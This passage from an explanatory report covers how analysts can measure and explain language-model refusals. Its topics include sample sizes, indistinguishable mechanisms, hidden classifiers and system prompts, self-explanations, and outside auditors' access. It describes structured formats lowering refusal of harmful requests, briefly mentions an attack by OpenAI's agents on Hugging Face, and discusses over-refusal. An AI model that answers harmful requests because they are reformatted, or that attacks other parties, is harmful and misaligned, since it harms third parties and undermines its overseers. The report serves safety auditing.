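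A design that needs fewer calls includes each segment in each prompt with a probability of one half. Every answer provides information about all 12 segments, so about 770 calls are enough to detect a 10-point average effect of any one of them, before any correction for multiple tests. This average gives every combination of segments equal weight, so it differs somewhat from the Shapley value. It can also differ from the effect of removing the segment from the full prompt, which may be what the analyst wants to explain. Many of the randomly assembled prompts may also be incoherent.

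### More answers or more requests?

The 385 answers per condition have to be independent, which in practice means that they come from 385 different requests. It is tempting to use fewer requests and ask each one several times, since writing good requests takes longer than making calls. But requests differ in how often a model refuses them, and repetition does nothing to average out those differences. With $k$ requests and $m$ answers to each, the standard error of the refusal rate is

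$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the refusal probability between requests, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between answers to the same request. At a refusal rate of 40%, the two add up to 0.24. If each is 0.12, the results are:

| Requests | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 390 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 39 | 10 | 5.8 points |
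| 39 | Unlimited | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 390 | 35 points |

The first, second and last rows all use 390 calls. With 39 requests, even an unlimited number of answers would leave a standard error more than twice that of 390 requests asked once each. The last row shows that a very precise estimate for the process question is almost no help in estimating how often the model refuses other harmless questions.

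A paired comparison cancels some of this variation, but the change of format can still affect some requests more than others, and only testing more requests can average that out. The requests should also differ in more than a noun, because an analyst who only asks questions of the form "How do I kill a …?" has tested only one pattern.

Repetition is useful for claims about a single prompt. The analyst has to ask the process question many times in both formats to show that a letter instruction changes the answer to this exact wording.

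### Two models with the same outputs

Suppose an analyst has measured everything correctly and found that a model refuses a harmful request 40% of the time as a plain question and 10% of the time in a structured format. Assume that the model refuses only if it recognises the request as harmful, so that

$$P(\text{refuse}) = P(\text{recognise}) \times P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{recognise})$$

These two invented models would both produce the observed rates:

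| Model and format | Recognises the request | Refuses once it has recognised it | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain question | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| A, structured format | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| B, plain question | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| B, structured format | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |

In Model A, the structured format stops the model from recognising the request. Model B recognises it as often as before but rarely refuses. If both models refuse 10% of the time and word their refusals and answers in the same way, every possible reply has the same probability under both. A million calls would estimate the refusal rate very precisely but would not show whether the format had reduced recognition or refusal after recognition. Token probabilities would not help, because they are also identical. Attribution would not help either if the models have the same refusal score for every combination of segments,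 because their Shapley values would then be the same.

Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable because the data would look the same whatever its value. Hidden states could resolve the ambiguity here, since researchers have found that open-weight models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. To fix the problem, the developer of Model A should train it to recognise harmful requests in more formats, whereas the developer of Model B should make it act on what it already recognises. The same ambiguity affects over-refusal.

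One test is to ask the model, in the same format, whether the request is harmful. Model B would probably answer yes more often than Model A, which would be useful evidence. But the question is a new prompt, and the inference assumes that the model detects harm in the same way when it answers the request itself. A third model might detect the harm only when asked about it. Each additional test rules out some explanations, and an explanation that survives many varied tests deserves more confidence than one that survives a single test. Several internal processes will still fit all the outputs.

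*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper about models' explanations of themselves, disputes, for language models, the assumption behind many faithfulness tests that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The paper's reason is that the same language model can give different outputs, and different explanations, when it receives the same prompt twice. Models A and B show the converse problem, since they give the same outputs by different processes.

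### Parts of the service that users can't see

An analyst who tests a commercial model is testing a whole service, and the chat model may be only one part of it. The table lists features such a service might have. Providers can change these features, so the analyst should check the documentation on the day of the test and keep a copy.

| Possible feature | How it can mislead | Partial check |
|---|---|---|
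| Hidden system prompt | The effect of a format may exist only in combination with the hidden text | Repeat the test through a developer interface, with a known system prompt |
| Separate classifier | A block looks like a refusal by the chat model | Record error codes and identical stock messages separately |
| Fallback model | A different model answers some of the prompts | Record the model name returned with each reply |
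| Concealed reasoning | The refusal may be settled in text that the user never sees | Repeat the test with reasoning switched off, if possible |
| Restricted token probabilities | The refusal opening may be missing from the list | Report an upper limit, or sample answers |
| Silent update | The model changes during the experiment | Mix the conditions at random and repeat some control prompts throughout |

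Hidden system prompts can strongly affect how often a model refuses. In the Llama 2 comparison, an outsider who didn't know about Meta's system prompt would have attributed the higher refusal rate to the model alone.

A classifier can create a format effect even when the chat model doesn't react to the format. Suppose the chat model refuses 10% of a set of requests, whether they are written as plain questions or placed inside a longer document. A separate classifier blocks 20% of the plain questions but none of the document versions. If blocks and refusals are independent, the service declines $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 28\%$ of the plain questions and 10% of the document versions. The 18-point difference comes entirely from the classifier. A classifier that sends flagged prompts to a fallback model instead of blocking them has a similar effect, which is harder to notice because the user gets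 an ordinary reply.

When a model's reasoning is hidden, someone who sees only the final answer can't cut the reasoning off after each sentence and sample new continuations, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did. A summary of the reasoning isn't enough, because the model has to continue from the original text.

Services that return token probabilities may list only the most likely tokens. If the least likely token on the list has a probability of 0.02 and "I" is absent, the probability of "I" could be anywhere between 0 and 0.02. That may be enough to show that an immediate refusal is unlikely, but not to measure a change from 0.001 to 0.01. If the service returns no probabilities, the analyst has to sample answers, and needs 299 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing an event with a probability of 1% at least once.

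### Open-weight stand-ins

When a production model is closed, an analyst can study an open-weight model that behaves similarly and assume the explanation carries over. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Broad findings, such as the existence of a direction that controls refusal, have held up well across open models. Explanations of particular format changes have been much less consistent. The head ablation for multiple-choice prompts and the interventions on the clinicians' guidance each gave different results in the two models tested.

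A model closely related to the target model is a better stand-in for it than an unrelated model of the same size. Lenses and probes have transferred from base models to models derived from them, and models from one family tend to share trigger words. But refusal rates can change sharply between generations of the same family. These comparisons are all between open models, so they don't show whether an explanation transfers to a much larger production model with different safety training.

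Before relying on a stand-in, the analyst should check that the format change affects the same requests in both models, since equal refusal rates are only weak evidence that the models are similar. Suppose the production model and the stand-in both refuse the same 40 plain questions, and each answers 22 of them when a format instruction is added. If the two sets of 22 were unrelated, they would still share about 12 requests ($22 \times 22 / 40$). An overlap of 20 would be strong evidence that the models respond alike, but an overlap of 12 would be no evidence of it.

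Even a perfect match would not prove that the two models share a mechanism, because Models A and B match perfectly but have different mechanisms. A stand-in is most useful for producing predictions that the analyst can test on the production model. For instance, if the stand-in's hidden states suggest that the demand for a letter matters and the options don't, the analyst can vary the two separately in prompts to the production model. If the prediction fails, the explanation doesn't carry over.

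### Asking the model why it refused

A chat model will usually give a reason for a refusal when asked. For example, it might answer that it declined the process question because the word "kill" suggested violence. This sounds plausible, but a person who had only read the question could have guessed the same reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* questions whether such self-explanations are faithful and describes them as unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

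Predicting a refusal is easier to check than explaining one. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Llama models to do this and measured how well they could tell requests they would refuse from requests they would answer. The measure was $d'$, from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. The function $z$ converts each rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a $d'$ of zero, and the models scored between 2.4 and 3.5. A model with scores in that range is right about 88% to 96% of the time if it makes both kinds of error equally often.

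Near the boundary between refusing and answering, $d'$ fell by 40% to 75%, and the same conversion gives an accuracy there of between 62% and 85%. This seriously limits the study of prompt structure, because a change of format is most likely to alter the model's answer when a request is near that boundary. Most errors involved requests rated "likely harmful", one level above the borderline category, and requests about weapons were the hardest to predict.

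A model can also have a high $d'$ and a strong bias. Llama 405B had a $d'$ of 3.29, but it predicted refusal too often and its confidence was poorly calibrated. For example, a hypothetical model with that score could predict 99.5% of its refusals but also predict refusal for 24% of the requests it goes on to answer. An analyst who used its predictions in place of measured refusals would overestimate over-refusal.

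A model can predict its own behaviour accurately without introspection. For example, it might correctly predict that it will refuse a question about weapons because its training data contained many refusals by chatbots. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls a self-report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and reserves the word "introspection" for faithful reports that are also grounded. A match with behaviour can't show whether a report is grounded, so the paper looks for evidence inside the model.

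The same paper shows that the faithfulness of a model's self-descriptions can change much more than its performance. At one point in training, a model's decisions correlated at 0.82 with the target, but its description of those decisions correlated at only 0.25 with what it did. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report on itself. Evidence that one version of a model describes itself well may therefore not apply to another version.

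*Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict how they would behave if their input were different. The training labels stayed fixed while the models' behaviour drifted, yet the models' predictions matched their new behaviour better than they matched the labels. This suggests that the predictions drew on something about the model itself. But these models were trained specifically to make such predictions, so users can't assume that an ordinary chat model has the same ability.

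An analyst can use matched prompts to test a model's explanation of its own refusal. If the explanation points to the safety reminder, the analyst tries one version of the prompt without the reminder and another without a different segment of similar length. Another useful comparison is a second model's prediction of the reason from the text alone. Suppose that, across 200 refused prompts, removing the segment named in the self-explanation ends the refusal in 90 cases, and removing the segment named by the second model does so in 84. The self-explanations would then be helpful for choosing what to test, but there would be little evidence that they draw on information about the refusals that an outside reader lacks.

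### Audits and the case for more access

How much access outside auditors need to AI systems is also disputed. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than the ability to send queries and read outputs. White-box access lets auditors examine a model's weights, hidden states and gradients, and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access, as the paper calls it, gives them information about training and deployment, such as documentation, code and internal test results. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, so that readers can interpret the results.

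When investigating a refusal, white-box access could distinguish Model A from Model B, while outside-the-box access could reveal a hidden system prompt or a classifier, which the chat model's hidden states might not show.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that it avoids some of the risks of stronger access. Querying a system repeatedly is easy, and the same method works whatever the system's internal design. The paper adds that the results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over testing a stand-in, provided that the auditor tests the same configuration that users get. The paper leaves open when stronger access is necessary. For refusals, that can reasonably depend on the purpose of the audit. Outputs are enough to check whether a product refuses too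 many harmless questions, but explaining why it does so requires more access.

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to address the security objection, such as letting auditors work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises. These safeguards don't remove all conflict. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes companies' fear that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. According to its sources, the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. Information that a company regards as a trade secret can also be relevant to a model's risks.

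Deeper access is also expensive, and time on site can be short. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. When three outside researchers investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, they had six days at OpenAI in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

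### Do embedded evaluators get to see hidden states?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic, which he leads, to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Employee-like access may or may not include access to hidden states. Later that month, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what information embedded evaluators should have.

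The later arrangements are more specific but leave the question partly open. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic aims to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

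Keeping the architecture secret would make hidden states harder to study, because an analyst has to know which layers and token positions to compare. But a company could still make this possible by providing a tool that returns the projection of a prompt's hidden state onto a chosen direction, without revealing how the model is built. Whether METR can do anything like this depends on what Anthropic's risk teams can do themselves.

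In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints and source code, depending on what each evaluation needs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Evaluators who can run one with their own code can record its hidden states, but those who may only send it prompts have output-only access to an unreleased model.

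Goodfire's role comes closest to an explicit commitment on access to hidden states. The company plans to use its interpretability platform to monitor training runs and debug undesired behaviour, which would ordinarily involve reading a model's internal activity. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mother Jones criticises the announcement for leaving the promised "deep access" undefined. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge but welcomes the choice of credible partners.

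These programmes help everyone else only as far as the evaluators can publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to in public. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need approval to publish. An outside analyst who wants to explain why a production model refuses the process question in one format and answers it in another will therefore usually still have to work from outputs.

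| Access | What an analyst can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a service | A structural feature or a segment changes how often the service declines | Whether the chat model or another part of the service declined, and why |
| Text and token probabilities | The same, and the feature changes the probability of a refusal opening, even if few sampled answers change | Whether the model recognised the request as harmful |
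| Text and the provider's records of versions, system prompts and classifier decisions | Which part of the service declined | How the chat model arrived at its own refusals |
| Full access to an open-weight stand-in | A component produces the change in the stand-in, and may do so in the production model | Whether the production model works the same way |
| Hidden states of the model itself, read only | The format changes, or doesn't change, the information about harm or refusal in these states | Whether the model uses that information |
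| Hidden states of the model itself, read and write | A component produces the change, for the prompts and model version tested | Whether the result holds for other prompts and later versions |
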